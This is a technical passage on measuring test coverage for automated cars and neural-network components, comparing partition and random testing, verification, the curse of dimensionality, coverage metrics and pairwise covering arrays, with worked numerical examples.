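Mori's dissertation, *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), summarizes the 2022 paper as finding that this kind of interpolation may not apply to components based on deep neural networks. This wording is more cautious than the paper's title. Developers therefore need evidence before they assume uniformity within a bin, but the finding doesn't show how often that assumption fails or how narrow the bins should be.

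One reply is that the problem mainly affects perception. Mori notes that developers use neural networks less often for planning, and researchers have tried to formalize planning, for example with the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. The margin condition can still work for brakes and planning software with explicit rules. Developers could therefore measure how reliably the network detects obstacles at each distance, then calculate whether the car can stop in time.

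This reply is reasonable for tests of individual components, but a test of the whole car includes its perception. A car can't brake for an obstacle it hasn't detected, however predictable its brakes are. Mori also notes that learned planning is becoming more common, so the margin condition may apply to a shrinking part of the car.

More recent work hasn't removed the difficulty. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) still lists a lack of robustness among the limitations of the networks used in automated driving. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) presents a way to bound a system's probability of error. It divides the system's possible states into discrete ones, which it acknowledges can introduce inaccuracies. To avoid them, it assumes that the perception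 component's estimates follow a single distribution in each combination of discrete state and environmental condition.

That assumption is weaker than within-bin uniformity, and more realistic for a camera. It allows the network to detect one obstacle and miss another in the same cell, as long as the error rate is the same throughout. Developers can check this by splitting a cell and comparing the error rates in the two halves. Suppose the network misses 1% of obstacles when the sun is between 15 and 20 degrees, and 21% when it is between 10 and 15. With equal numbers of recordings from each half, the cell's average is 11%, which is wrong by 10 percentage points for both halves.

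### Testing every bin or testing at random

If the bins aren't uniform, developers might do just as well to ignore them and choose their tests at random. Hamlet and Taylor compared the two methods by the probability that they reveal at least one failure. If a system fails on a share θ of all inputs, n random tests reveal a failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)^n

If the tester instead divides the inputs into K bins, with failure rates θ1 to θK, and runs n1 to nK tests in them, the probability is

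1 − (1 − θ1)^n1 × (1 − θ2)^n2 × ... × (1 − θK)^nK

Either method can win. Suppose the developers can afford four tests in rain between 0 and 100 mm/h. They can run one at a random point in each of the example car's four rain bins, one in each of four bins that are all 25 mm/h wide, or all four at random points in the full range. The table gives the probability of finding a fault that affects only the stated rain intensities:

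| Where the car fails | One test in each of the example's bins | One test in each of four equal bins | Four tests anywhere in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 mm/h | 19.6% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 60–70 mm/h | 20.0% | 40.0% | 34.4% |

The example's bins are much better at finding the first fault, because moderate rain takes up about 5% of the range but gets a quarter of the tests. They are worse at finding the second, because violent rain takes up half of the range but gets only a quarter of the tests.

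The equal bins beat random testing in both rows. In 1991, Weyuker and Jeng showed mathematically that partition testing can be better or worse than random testing, but is never worse if the bins are equally large and get equal numbers of tests. With one test in each of K equal bins, the probability that every test passes is the product of the bins' pass probabilities. This is never larger than the product of K copies of their average, which is the probability that K random tests all pass. Dividing the range equally therefore can't raise the probability that every test passes despite the fault.

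The advantage of equal bins over random testing is often small, however. Hamlet and Taylor calculated it for bins that a random input is equally likely to hit, in the case most favourable to partition testing, where all the failures are in one bin. If the example car had 120 such bins and failed in one test out of a thousand, one test per bin would find a failure with probability 12%, and 120 random tests would find one with probability 11.3%. In this model, random testing is at worst about 63% as effective as partition testing. It is that much less effective only when the system always fails in one bin and there are about 1/θ bins, where θ is the overall failure rate.

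Hamlet and Taylor also ran simulations in which some bins were more likely than others. They used an earlier model by Duran and Ntafos and varied the number of bins, the failure rates and the number of tests per bin. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every case. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 bins. Making the bins more homogeneous helped partition testing only slightly.

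Partition testing had a clear advantage when the tester put more tests where failures were likely. The example car's narrow bins for a low sun are useful for this reason, even if they aren't uniform. The bins below 20 degrees cover less than a quarter of the range but get two-fifths of the sun tests, which helps if glare causes many of the car's failures. A grid with equal bins doesn't have this advantage.

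Finding a failure is also different from showing that failures are rare in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to automated vehicles in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. They treat scenario-based testing as a form of partition testing and driving many miles as a form of random testing, and find that neither is always better. They also warn that testers can find many faults without making a vehicle much safer. They cite an older study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

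The two rain faults illustrate this. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that 8% of driving is in moderate rain and 0.1% in violent rain, spread evenly within each bin. The fault at 4–5 mm/h then affects about 1.6% of driving, and the fault at 60–70 mm/h affects 0.02%. Fixing the first would prevent almost 80 times as many failures, although that fault covers a tenth as much of the rainfall range.

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring safety by the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. With bins, this is

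p1θ1 + p2θ2 + ... + pKθK

where p_i is the exposure of bin i and θ_i is its failure rate in operation. Tests in bins can therefore support an estimate of risk, but developers need the exposures, the distribution of conditions inside each bin and enough tests to estimate each failure rate.

Hamlet and Taylor similarly conclude that passing tests aimed at likely failures gives little assurance about how often the system will fail, because those tests don't represent ordinary use. They still recommend partition testing for catastrophic failures that are too rare for random tests to find. A developer worried about violent rain should test in it deliberately, because only about one in a thousand random drives would encounter it.

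### Refining bins near the pass/fail boundary

The ideal bins for a system would separate every pass from every failure. Hamlet and Taylor call such a partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing", because a tester who could draw it would already know where the program fails. But developers can approach it gradually by using their first results to decide where to test next.

In the braking example, the car passes at 50 km/h and fails just below 60. The developers can repeatedly test the midpoint between the highest speed that passed and the lowest that failed:

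| Test speed (km/h) | Result | Remaining interval (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Pass | 55–60 |
| 57.5 | Fail | 55–57.5 |
| 56.25 | Fail | 55–56.25 |
| 55.625 | Pass | 55.625–56.25 |

Six tests, including the first two, locate the boundary to within 0.625 km/h. Dividing the whole bin into pieces of that width and testing each one would take 32 tests. The developers can then improve the brakes or the sensors, or limit the car to a lower speed when it can see only 20 metres ahead.

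This search assumes that the car passes at all speeds below the boundary and fails at all speeds above it. If a software fault also made the car fail between 43 and 44 km/h, the search would never find it. A few random tests in the parts of the bin that appear safe would reduce this risk, but a single test chosen at random between 40 and 55 km/h would have only a one in fifteen chance of finding that fault.

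The boundary can also move when other attributes change. With braking at 6, 5 and 4 m/s², the highest safe speeds are 55.8, 50.9 and 45.5 km/h. A bin edge at 55.8 km/h is correct only on the dry road, so the developers have to repeat the search for wetter roads. They should also keep the original grid to calculate the coverage ratio, because splitting only the well-tested bins can inflate the ratio.

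For perception, developers can search for the point where accuracy becomes too low. *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, describes measuring a network's robustness by checking its accuracy on many datasets made by altering the input data. A developer could darken the same 1,000 images in steps to find the level at which accuracy drops below 95%. Accuracy over 1,000 images is likely to change more smoothly than the result for any single image, so the search is more reliable. But a darkened daytime image lacks the headlights and reflections of a real night, so the developer would have to confirm the result with real recordings.

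### Proving a property for every point of a cell

For some networks, developers can use verification software instead of assuming uniformity. Given a range for each input, the software either proves that no input within those ranges produces a particular output or finds one that does.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, applied this to a version of VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system discussed earlier. They used 231 grid points for relative altitude and 44 for the aircraft's vertical rate, which make 230 and 43 intervals. With 41 time values and nine previous advisories, this gives

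230 × 43 × 41 × 9 = 3,649,410 cells

This is about 48 times as many cells as the reduced grid Stefani and colleagues used for their simulations. For each cell, the software checked whether the network could give each of the nine instructions. That took 32.8 million queries and 175 hours of processor time. The time needed depends heavily on the software and the networks, since the same two researchers' other VerticalCAS study ran more queries in under six hours.

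An aircraft's path depends on a series of instructions, so knowing the possible instructions in one cell isn't enough to show that the aircraft will be safe. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, given every possible instruction and every acceleration they allowed for the pilot. They repeated this for the full 40 seconds before the two aircraft would meet. None of the cells reachable at the end had a vertical gap of less than 100 feet, so a near collision was impossible under their assumptions.

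The proof covers every point in every cell, but it still depends on how accurately its assumptions describe the pilot and the aircraft. The basic analysis assumed that pilots respond immediately and stay within set acceleration limits of at most a third of gravity. When the researchers allowed accelerations of up to half of gravity, they could no longer guarantee safety.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how often cells are uniform. A simulated car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. A neural network uses the car's position and velocity to choose between pushing left, pushing right and doing nothing. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible positions and velocities into 341,523 cells. They then compared verification software with a test of 100 random points per cell:

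| Method | Actions found, added up over all cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random points per cell | 344,126 | 173 seconds |
| ReluVal (verification software) | 344,127 | 73 seconds |
| Reluplex (verification software) | 344,130 | 15.9 hours |

ReluVal found every action that the network could take in each cell. Reluplex reported three more, but they occurred just outside the cells' boundaries. Every cell has at least one action, and ReluVal's total exceeds the number of cells by 2,604, so at most 2,604 cells (0.8%) can contain more than one action. In the other cells, at least 99.2% of the total, a single test would have been enough to identify the network's choice. Across all cells, one test per cell would have missed 2,604 actions, while 100 tests per cell missed only one.

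These results suggest that narrow cells are usually uniform, at least for a small network with two inputs. But the exceptions matter, because they lie where the network's decision changes. ReluVal also took less time than the random tests, so a complete check isn't always slower than sampling.

The cells were this narrow partly because Julian and Kochenderfer split some larger ones. Their method overestimates where the car can go, because if the car could reach even part of a cell, the method treats it as if it could be anywhere in that cell. With large cells, the calculation could wrongly suggest that the car might stay in one cell forever, so they split such cells until the problem disappeared. They did most of the splitting at low speeds, near the bottom of the valley and on a slope that the car could barely climb.

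A failed proof therefore doesn't necessarily mean the system is unsafe. When the researchers added random disturbances to the car's acceleration, they could prove that it would reach the top for disturbances up to 0.25, where a full push is 1. In simulations with the worst disturbance at each step, it still reached the top at every level below 0.5. They attribute part of this gap to the size of the cells. Smaller cells would narrow it, but the number of cells grows quickly as they shrink, especially with more attributes.

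Applying the same method to a camera is much harder. VerticalCAS receives three numbers, so a cell of the grid specifies a range for each input. A camera network receives many thousands of pixel values, and a sun elevation of 10 to 20 degrees doesn't translate into a simple range for each one. The example car's developers might prove that its braking software responds correctly to every combination of speed and detected distance in a cell. But they would still have to rely on samples to find out how often the camera detects the obstacle at that distance.

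## Why full coverage grows exponentially with the number of attributes

The example car's three attributes make 120 cells. If the developers add wind as a fourth attribute, with five bins, each cell splits into five and the total becomes 600. A fifth attribute with five bins brings it to 3,000. In general, if each of n attributes has b bins, the first attribute gives b cells, the second divides each of those into b, and so on, so

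number of cells = b × b × ... × b = b^n

With five bins per attribute, the total soon exceeds what anyone can test:

| Attributes | Cells | Most that a million tests can cover | Time for one test per cell, at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 100% | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 15,625 | 100% | 4.3 hours |
| 8 | 390,625 | 100% | 4.5 days |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10.2% | 113 days |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 0.41% | 7.7 years |
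| 15 | 30,517,578,125 | 0.0033% | 967 years |

An ordinary ODD can easily have ten attributes, such as rain, sun elevation, speed, wind, visibility, road surface, lane width, curvature, gradient and traffic density. Describing what the other road users are doing would take more.

More computing power extends full coverage to only a few more attributes. With b bins per attribute, N tests can fill every cell for at most ln N / ln b attributes. With five bins each, a million tests are enough for eight attributes and a billion are enough for twelve, so a thousand times as many tests allow only four more attributes. Narrower bins increase the number of tests needed. Doubling the number of bins per attribute multiplies the number of cells by 2^n for n attributes, which is 8 for three attributes and 1,024 for ten.

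The exponential growth comes entirely from requiring combinations of bins. Covering each attribute separately avoids it. Ten attributes with five bins each have 50 bins in total, and five well-chosen tests can hit all of them.

The same limit applies to labelled image collections. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* mentions ImageNet-X, which adds 16 human annotations, such as pose, background and lighting, to each image in a standard test set. That set has 50 images for each of 1,000 kinds of object. Even if every annotation were just yes or no, there would be 2^16 = 65,536 combinations, and the 50 images of one kind of object could cover at most 0.08% of them.

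### Bellman's curse of dimensionality

Engineers often call this growth the "curse of dimensionality". The phrase comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who used it in his 1957 book on planning, *Dynamic Programming*.

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) considers processes in which someone makes a series of decisions, such as how much a factory should produce each month. The classical method was to list every possible sequence of decisions, calculate the return from each and choose the best. If the factory has five options a month for ten months, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 sequences, the same as the number of cells for ten attributes with five bins each. Bellman called this the "price of excessive dimensionality" and blamed it on "a demand for too much information".

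He solved this by working out the best next decision for each state the factory could be in, starting from the last month and working backwards. If the state is the amount of stock, and there are 100 possible levels, this takes 10 × 100 × 5 = 5,000 calculations instead of almost ten million.

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe a state. A factory with three products and 100 stock levels for each has a million states, and one with ten products has 10^20. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) considered dynamic programming extremely efficient for one state variable and feasible for two on the computers of the time, but they ran into memory difficulties with three or more. They wanted to use extra computing time to make up for memory "which does not exist".

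Bellman's shortcut worked because the best next decision depends only on the present state, not on how the factory got there. A rule that every cell must contain a test uses no such knowledge about the system. To test fewer cells, developers need to know something about the car or its surroundings that makes some tests unnecessary.

### Why random collection takes longer

The figures in the table assume that every test lands in a new cell. Developers can arrange this in a simulator, but a car collecting data on public roads will keep returning to cells it has already visited.

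Suppose that all M cells are equally likely and that k of them already contain a test. The next random test lands in a new cell with probability (M − k)/M, so the developers need M/(M − k) tests on average to fill one more. Adding up these waits from the first cell to the last gives

M/M + M/(M − 1) + ... + M/1 = M × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/M) ≈ M(ln M + 0.577)

This is the coupon-collector problem, named after people who try to complete a set of coupons from packets they can't see into. Covering all 120 of the example car's cells takes about 644 random tests on average. The first 60 cells take about 83 of those tests, and the last cell alone takes 120.

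With ten attributes and five bins each, full coverage takes about 163 million random tests, or 16.7 times the number of cells. With twelve attributes, it takes about 4.9 billion, or 19.9 times the number of cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and random testing multiplies it by a factor that grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of attributes.

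Rare cells can matter much more than this factor. A cell that a random test hits with probability q takes 1/q tests on average, however quickly the others fill up. In an earlier example, 0.1% of driving was in violent rain, and 5% of that was faster than 80 km/h. These conditions make up ten of the 120 cells, with five sun bins and two speed bins. If they are equally likely, each has a probability of one in 200,000. Filling all ten takes

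200,000 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10) ≈ 586,000

random tests on average, about 900 times as many as the whole grid would take with equally likely cells.

Developers can avoid the wait by creating data for the cells they choose. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* does this with software that generates images from a written description of the combination. Its illustrated examples use 400 images per combination. Generating images solves the problem of rarity, as long as the images are realistic, but the number of cells still grows exponentially. At 400 images each, the 9,765,625 cells would need 3.9 billion images.

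### The same growth without bins

The number of tests needed for full coverage still grows exponentially with the number of attributes if the developers measure coverage without bins. For example, they could drop the grid and require only that every possible combination of conditions has a test that differs from it by at most a tenth of the range in each attribute, which for speed means at most 12 km/h.

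Each test then covers at most one fifth of the range in each attribute. With n attributes, it covers a box that fills at most (1/5)^n of the domain. The boxes must fill the whole domain, so the developers need at least 5^n tests. Exactly 5^n are enough if they test every combination of five evenly spaced values per attribute. For speed, these values would be 12, 36, 60, 84 and 108 km/h. A grid with five bins per attribute needs the same number of tests, although the requirement doesn't involve bins. More generally, if every point in the domain must have a test within a fraction d of the range in each attribute, the developers need at least (1/(2d))^n tests.

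Measuring distance in a straight line makes the requirement stricter, because a test can be close in each attribute but too far away overall. If the developers scale every attribute to run from 0 to 1, a test covers a ball of radius 0.1 instead of a box with sides of 0.2. In ten dimensions the ball has about a 400th of the box's volume, so they would need at least 3.9 billion tests.

The safety margins in the previous section lead to a similar result. A test clears its whole cell if its margin is larger than the most that changes in all the attributes together can reduce it within the cell. Suppose the margin falls equally fast along every scaled attribute, and each test has just enough margin for changes adding up to 0.3. With three attributes, the edges of a cell can be 0.1 from the test in each direction, which gives five bins per attribute. With ten attributes, they can be only 0.03 away,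 which gives 17 bins per attribute and 17^10, or about 2 trillion, cells. So if the developers add attributes and keep five bins for each, the number of cells grows and each test also becomes weaker evidence about its cell.

Mathematicians have proved that the computation needed to solve many high-dimensional problems grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, whatever algorithm is used, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Curse of dimension*. Its examples include approximating a function and finding its lowest point in a region. The second resembles a tester's search for the conditions with the smallest safety margin. If all we know about the margin is how fast it can change, any large enough gap between tests could contain a failure.

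The article also names exceptions, including convex optimization, where the function is shaped like a bowl and every downhill path leads towards the lowest point. Simple shapes can help testers too. If more rain, more speed and a lower sun always made stopping harder, passing one test at the worst value of every attribute would be enough to verify the whole domain, whether it had three attributes or thirty. But for a camera, the worst conditions could be somewhere in the middle of the range.

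### Hulls, spheres and density estimates

Several coverage measures directly use the positions of the tests. Hirschle, Kirov, Aievola and Adamy compared some of them in *Coverage-Driven Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning Assurance* (2024), which Stefani and colleagues summarize in both of their 2026 papers.

One of these measures is based on the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the tests. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026), a paper on choosing experiments for physical systems, divides the area of the hull by the area of the region of interest:

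coverage = area of the hull / area of the region

If the example car's developers consider only rain and speed, four tests at the extreme combinations (dry and slow, dry and fast, wet and slow, wet and fast) give 100% hull coverage. All the conditions in between count as covered, although nobody has tested them. Further tests in the middle can't raise the figure, a limitation that Hirschle and colleagues criticized. For the same reason, *FINALLY* (2026), which uses hull volume to choose varied datasets for research on recommender systems, interprets it as spread and not as strict coverage.

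The hull can also make coverage look tiny when there are more attributes. Suppose the developers test both ends of each attribute's range while keeping the others in the middle. For n attributes, the hull of these 2n tests fills 1/n! of the domain, where n! is 1 × 2 × ... × n. That is 50% for two attributes, 17% for three and less than 0.00003% for ten. To reach 100%, they would have to test all 2^n corners, or 1,024 for ten attributes.

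The hull is also difficult to compute. With a thousand tests and ten attributes, it can have up to about 8 trillion faces. Checking whether a point lies inside the hull is much easier, so developers could estimate the hull's volume by checking a random sample of points. This would be practical, but it would still count untested conditions in the middle of the hull as covered.

Another measure draws a sphere around each test and counts everything inside it as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius. Suppose the developers test the car at 20, 60 and 100 km/h and consider only speed, so that each sphere is just an interval:

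| Radius (km/h) | Lengths of the three intervals added up, divided by 120 km/h | Share of speeds from 0 to 120 km/h within the radius of a test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 150% | 100% |

According to Stefani and colleagues, Hirschle and colleagues found that the sphere measure could exceed 100%. The last row shows two ways this can happen. The intervals overlap, so adding their lengths counts some speeds twice, and two of them extend beyond the ends of the range. Counting each speed once, and only inside the range, keeps the figure at or below 100%, but the developers still have to choose the radius. Here a radius of 20 has the same effect as three bins, each 40 km/h wide.

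The choice of radius matters even more with many attributes. For ten attributes scaled from 0 to 1, a million spheres of radius 0.1 can fill at most 0.026% of the domain. Increasing the radius to 0.23 raises this upper bound to 100%, because the spheres' volumes then add up to more than the volume of the domain.

Some researchers let the data determine the radius. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) measures how well artificial datasets, used to train models for tables of data, cover a set of real ones. Each artificial dataset is the centre of a ball that extends to its fifth-nearest neighbour, so isolated datasets get large balls. The paper acknowledges that a real dataset may count as covered because it falls inside one large ball around an isolated artificial dataset.

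That would be dangerous in a safety argument. Suppose the developers test the car at 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 100 km/h. The test at 100 has its fifth-nearest neighbour at 12, so its ball has a radius of 88 km/h and covers every speed from 12 to 120. The ball around the test at 10 has a radius of 10 km/h and covers the rest. Coverage is therefore 100%, even though there is no test between 20 and 100 km/h. The paper also reports the average number of balls that contain each target, which helps to reveal this kind of thin coverage, and repeats the calculation with 1 to 20 neighbours.

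An alpha shape follows the outline of the tests more closely than their convex hull, and a parameter, α, controls how closely. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2021) builds such shapes from driving data. As α approaches zero, the shape shrinks to the tests themselves, which have no volume, and as α grows without limit, it becomes the convex hull. Ecologists use a related shape to estimate an animal's territory from its recorded positions. *A survey and a new selection criterion for statistical home range estimation* (2018) reports that this shape leaves out large areas that the hull includes but the animal never visited. If the shape's radius is small, the estimated territory breaks into fragments, and if it is large, the territory is nearly identical to the hull.

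Hirschle and colleagues proposed two new metrics, and Stefani and colleagues describe one of them, which uses kernel density estimation, as promising. This method replaces each test with a small hill, or kernel, and adds up the hills. With N tests x1 to xN, the estimated density at a point x is

f(x) = [K((x − x1)/h) + ... + K((x − xN)/h)] / (N × h^n)

where K is the shape of the hill and h, the bandwidth, is its width. A low density shows where tests are missing. To get a percentage, developers could calculate the share of the domain where the density exceeds some threshold, which they would also have to choose.

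Unlike the hull, the density reflects every test, and computing it at one point takes only one pass through the data. According to Stefani and colleagues, the metric scales better than the others and can locate regions of low coverage. But the choice of bandwidth can create or hide a gap. Suppose the hills are bell curves and there are two tests, at 40 and 80 km/h. With a bandwidth of 5 km/h, the density at 60 km/h is about 1,500 times lower than at 40, which correctly shows a gap. With a bandwidth of 20 km/h, it is 7% higher than at 40, so the untested speed looks better covered than the tested one. If the hills were flat blocks, the method would count the tests within the bandwidth h of each point, like a bin of width 2h that moves along the range.

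Kernel density estimation also needs more data as attributes are added. For smooth densities, its average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−4/(4 + n)) when the bandwidth is well chosen. Ignoring constants, ten attributes therefore need about 400,000 tests to match the accuracy that 100 tests give with one attribute. Each calculation is quick, but searching the whole domain for low densities also becomes harder with more attributes.

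All of these distances also depend on how developers compare different units, such as how many millimetres of rain per hour count as much as 10 km/h of speed. If they divide each attribute by its range, a tenth of the range is 10 mm/h of rain, so a test on a dry road also covers the start of heavy rain at 7.6 mm/h. A grid avoids this because each attribute can have its own uneven bins.

A measure based on Voronoi cells needs no radius or bandwidth. A test's Voronoi cell is the part of the domain closer to it than to any other test, so large cells indicate gaps. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* measures how much these cells vary in size, and recommends reading such measures together with the hull ratio. This combination is more informative than any single percentage, because a hull with a large hole would have some very large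 Voronoi cells. But it requires a common scale for the attributes, and it doesn't show how small a gap must be for the car to be safe.

### What can slow the growth

Full coverage requires testing all b^n cells only if every combination is possible and matters. Developers who know that some combinations are impossible or unimportant can test fewer cells, but each way of reducing the number requires a different kind of knowledge.

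Some attributes depend on others. At a fixed location, the date and time determine the sun's elevation, so adding sun elevation to a list that already contains both multiplies the nominal number of cells by five but creates few new possibilities. Stefani and colleagues call such a relationship deterministic, because developers can derive it from physical laws and remove the combinations it rules out.

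Other relationships are only statistical. For example, fog is more common when there is little wind, but fog and wind can occur together. Developers can describe such relationships with a copula, a function that combines the separate distributions of several attributes into a joint one. Stefani and colleagues cite work by Höhndorf and others that uses vine copulas, which link attributes in pairs, to estimate the probability of failure while concentrating on realistic conditions. Ten attributes have 45 pairs, and each pairwise copula adds parameters that developers may have to measure.

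A dependence model assigns a probability to every cell but doesn't remove any. If every cell must contain a test, even a cell with a probability of one in a billion needs one. Stefani and colleagues therefore conclude that dependence models don't directly help to meet this requirement. Developers can use them to decide which cells to test first, or to exclude very unlikely cells if the certification authority agrees.

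An authority that agrees to this should limit the total probability of the excluded cells, not just the probability of each one. With ten attributes, developers might exclude 5 million cells that each have a probability of one in 100 million. Together, those cells make up 5% of driving. The model also has to be accurate for rare combinations, where it has the least data. A correlation in recordings of human drivers, such as lower speeds in heavy rain, may not hold for an automated car.

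Removing impossible combinations also has a limited effect. The exclusions in the VerticalCAS study removed 60% of the cells, which divides the total by 2.5. On a grid with five bins per attribute, removing one attribute would divide it by five. A one-time reduction doesn't slow exponential growth, so each new attribute would need to bring its own exclusions. If the earlier attributes always left only two of a new attribute's five bins possible, the total would roughly double with each addition instead of growing fivefold. Ten such attributes would have about a thousand possible cells, but the number would still grow exponentially.

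Choosing test values by exposure, as Weissensteiner and Stettinger do, can reduce the number of values per attribute, but developers still have to combine those values. Six values for each of ten attributes make about 60 million combinations. Stefani and colleagues note that an earlier version of this method doesn't account for complex interactions between attributes and therefore remains vulnerable to the curse of dimensionality.

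Dividing the ODD into smaller domains can reduce the number of cells much further, but only if each domain needs fewer attributes. Stefani and colleagues mention a proposal by Schäfer and Cichon to split an ODD into "micro-ODDs" and build the argument for completeness from these parts. Suppose four of a car's ten attributes, such as the number of pedestrians, matter only in towns, and another four matter only on motorways. Towns and motorways then need six attributes each, which gives 2 × 5^6 = 31,250 cells instead of 9,765,625. The developers would have to show that the four attributes they leave out of each domain don't matter there, even though pedestrians, for example, can occasionally appear on motorways.

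Removing attributes that have no effect anywhere shrinks the grid the most. If only three of the ten attributes affected the car's behaviour, 125 cells would be enough. But developers can't find out which attributes matter by varying one at a time. Lane width might make no difference on a calm, dry day but cause the car to leave its lane at 110 km/h in a strong crosswind. Checking lane width in every combination of the other nine attributes would mean testing the full grid.

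The design of the system sometimes provides better evidence. If a neural network has no input that depends on an attribute, the attribute can't change the network's output, but it can still change the effect of that output. For example, a network that receives only the car's speed and the distance to an obstacle will brake equally hard uphill and downhill, but the car needs more distance to stop downhill.

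## Covering pairs and triples instead of every combination

Proving that an attribute never matters is hard, but developers can make the weaker assumption that each failure depends on only a few attributes. Suppose the example car fails in heavy rain whenever the sun is below 10 degrees, at any speed. Six of the 120 cells combine those two bins, and a test in any of the six would reveal the failure. If every failure involved at most two attributes, the developers would have to test every pair of bins from different attributes, but not every cell.

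### Building a covering array

t-way coverage is the share of value combinations covered, taken over every group of t attributes. For t = 1 it is per-attribute coverage, and when t equals the number of attributes it is joint coverage. The example car has 74 pairs of bins, and each test covers three of them (rain with sun, rain with speed, and sun with speed). The six tests from the first example cover 18 different pairs. They therefore have 100% coverage for t = 1, 24% for t = 2 and 5% for t = 3.

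A covering array is a set of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once. For t = 2, the example car needs at least 30 tests, because sun and speed have 5 × 6 = 30 combinations and each test covers only one. Thirty are also enough. The developers can draw a grid with one square for each combination of sun and speed, then fill in the four rain bins in rotation, starting each row one bin later than the row above:

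| Sun elevation | 0–20 km/h | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 | 100–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Violent | Light | Moderate |
| 10–20° | Moderate | Heavy | Violent | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
| 20–40° | Heavy | Violent | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Violent |
| 40–60° | Violent | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Violent | Light |
| 60–90° | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Violent | Light | Moderate |

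Every row and every column contains all four rain bins, so these 30 tests pair each rain bin with every sun bin and with every speed bin. They cover all 74 pairs but only 25% of the cells.

Heavy rain with the sun below 10 degrees appears in only one test, at 40 to 60 km/h. If the car fails in those conditions at every speed, this test reveals it. If the car fails only above 80 km/h, the array misses the failure, and the developers can still truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage.

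### Why a few tests cover so many pairs

The savings are much larger with more attributes. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider 20 attributes. With three classes each, these have 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 full combinations. There are 190 ways to choose two of the attributes, and each choice has nine combinations of classes, which makes 1,710 pairs. There are 1,140 ways to choose three, with 27 combinations each, which makes 30,780 triples. (The paper prints 10,260 for the triples, a slip that comes from multiplying 1,140 by 9.)

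One test covers 190 of the 1,710 pairs at once, so a small number of tests can cover them all. The following nine tests cover every pair for four attributes, A to D, with classes 1 to 3:

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
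| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

To extend this to 20 attributes, the developers can give each attribute its own three-letter code made from the letters A to D, such as ABA or DCB. In the first nine tests, each attribute takes its classes from the column named by the first letter of its code. The next nine tests use the second letter, and the last nine use the third. Any two codes differ in at least one position, and in the nine tests for that position the two attributes take all nine combinations of their classes. Test 1 is the same in all three groups, so 25 different tests cover all 1,710 pairs of classes, using about one in 139 million of the possible combinations of all 20 attributes.

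There are 64 three-letter codes, so the same 25 tests would be enough for 64 attributes. A fourth letter would allow 256 attributes with only eight more tests. The number of tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attributes, while the size of the full grid grows exponentially.

For larger t, a general argument gives an upper limit. With three classes per attribute, a random test contains any particular t-way combination with probability 1/3^t. On average it therefore covers that share of the combinations still missing, and at least one possible test must do as well as the average. If the developers always choose such a test, the number of missing combinations shrinks by at least that share each time:

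| t | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests possible in principle | Tests that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,710 | 9 | 25 |
| 3 | 30,780 | 27 | 274 |
| 6 | 28,256,040 | 729 | 12,499 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 3,486,784,401 | 3,486,784,401 |

At one test per second, a simulator could run 12,499 tests in a few hours. High pairwise coverage is easy to reach by accident, though. If all classes are equally likely, 25 random tests cover about 95% of the pairs and 61% of the triples. A report of 95% pairwise coverage is therefore weak evidence that anyone planned the tests carefully, and triple coverage would be more informative.

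### Measuring tests that already exist

Developers can also calculate t-way coverage for tests they designed for other purposes. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, does this for 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables, most of which have two values. Engineers had written the tests by careful judgement, without aiming to cover combinations. The tests contained every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables. By the general argument above, fewer than 350 tests would have been enough to cover every combination for every pair, if all combinations were possible.

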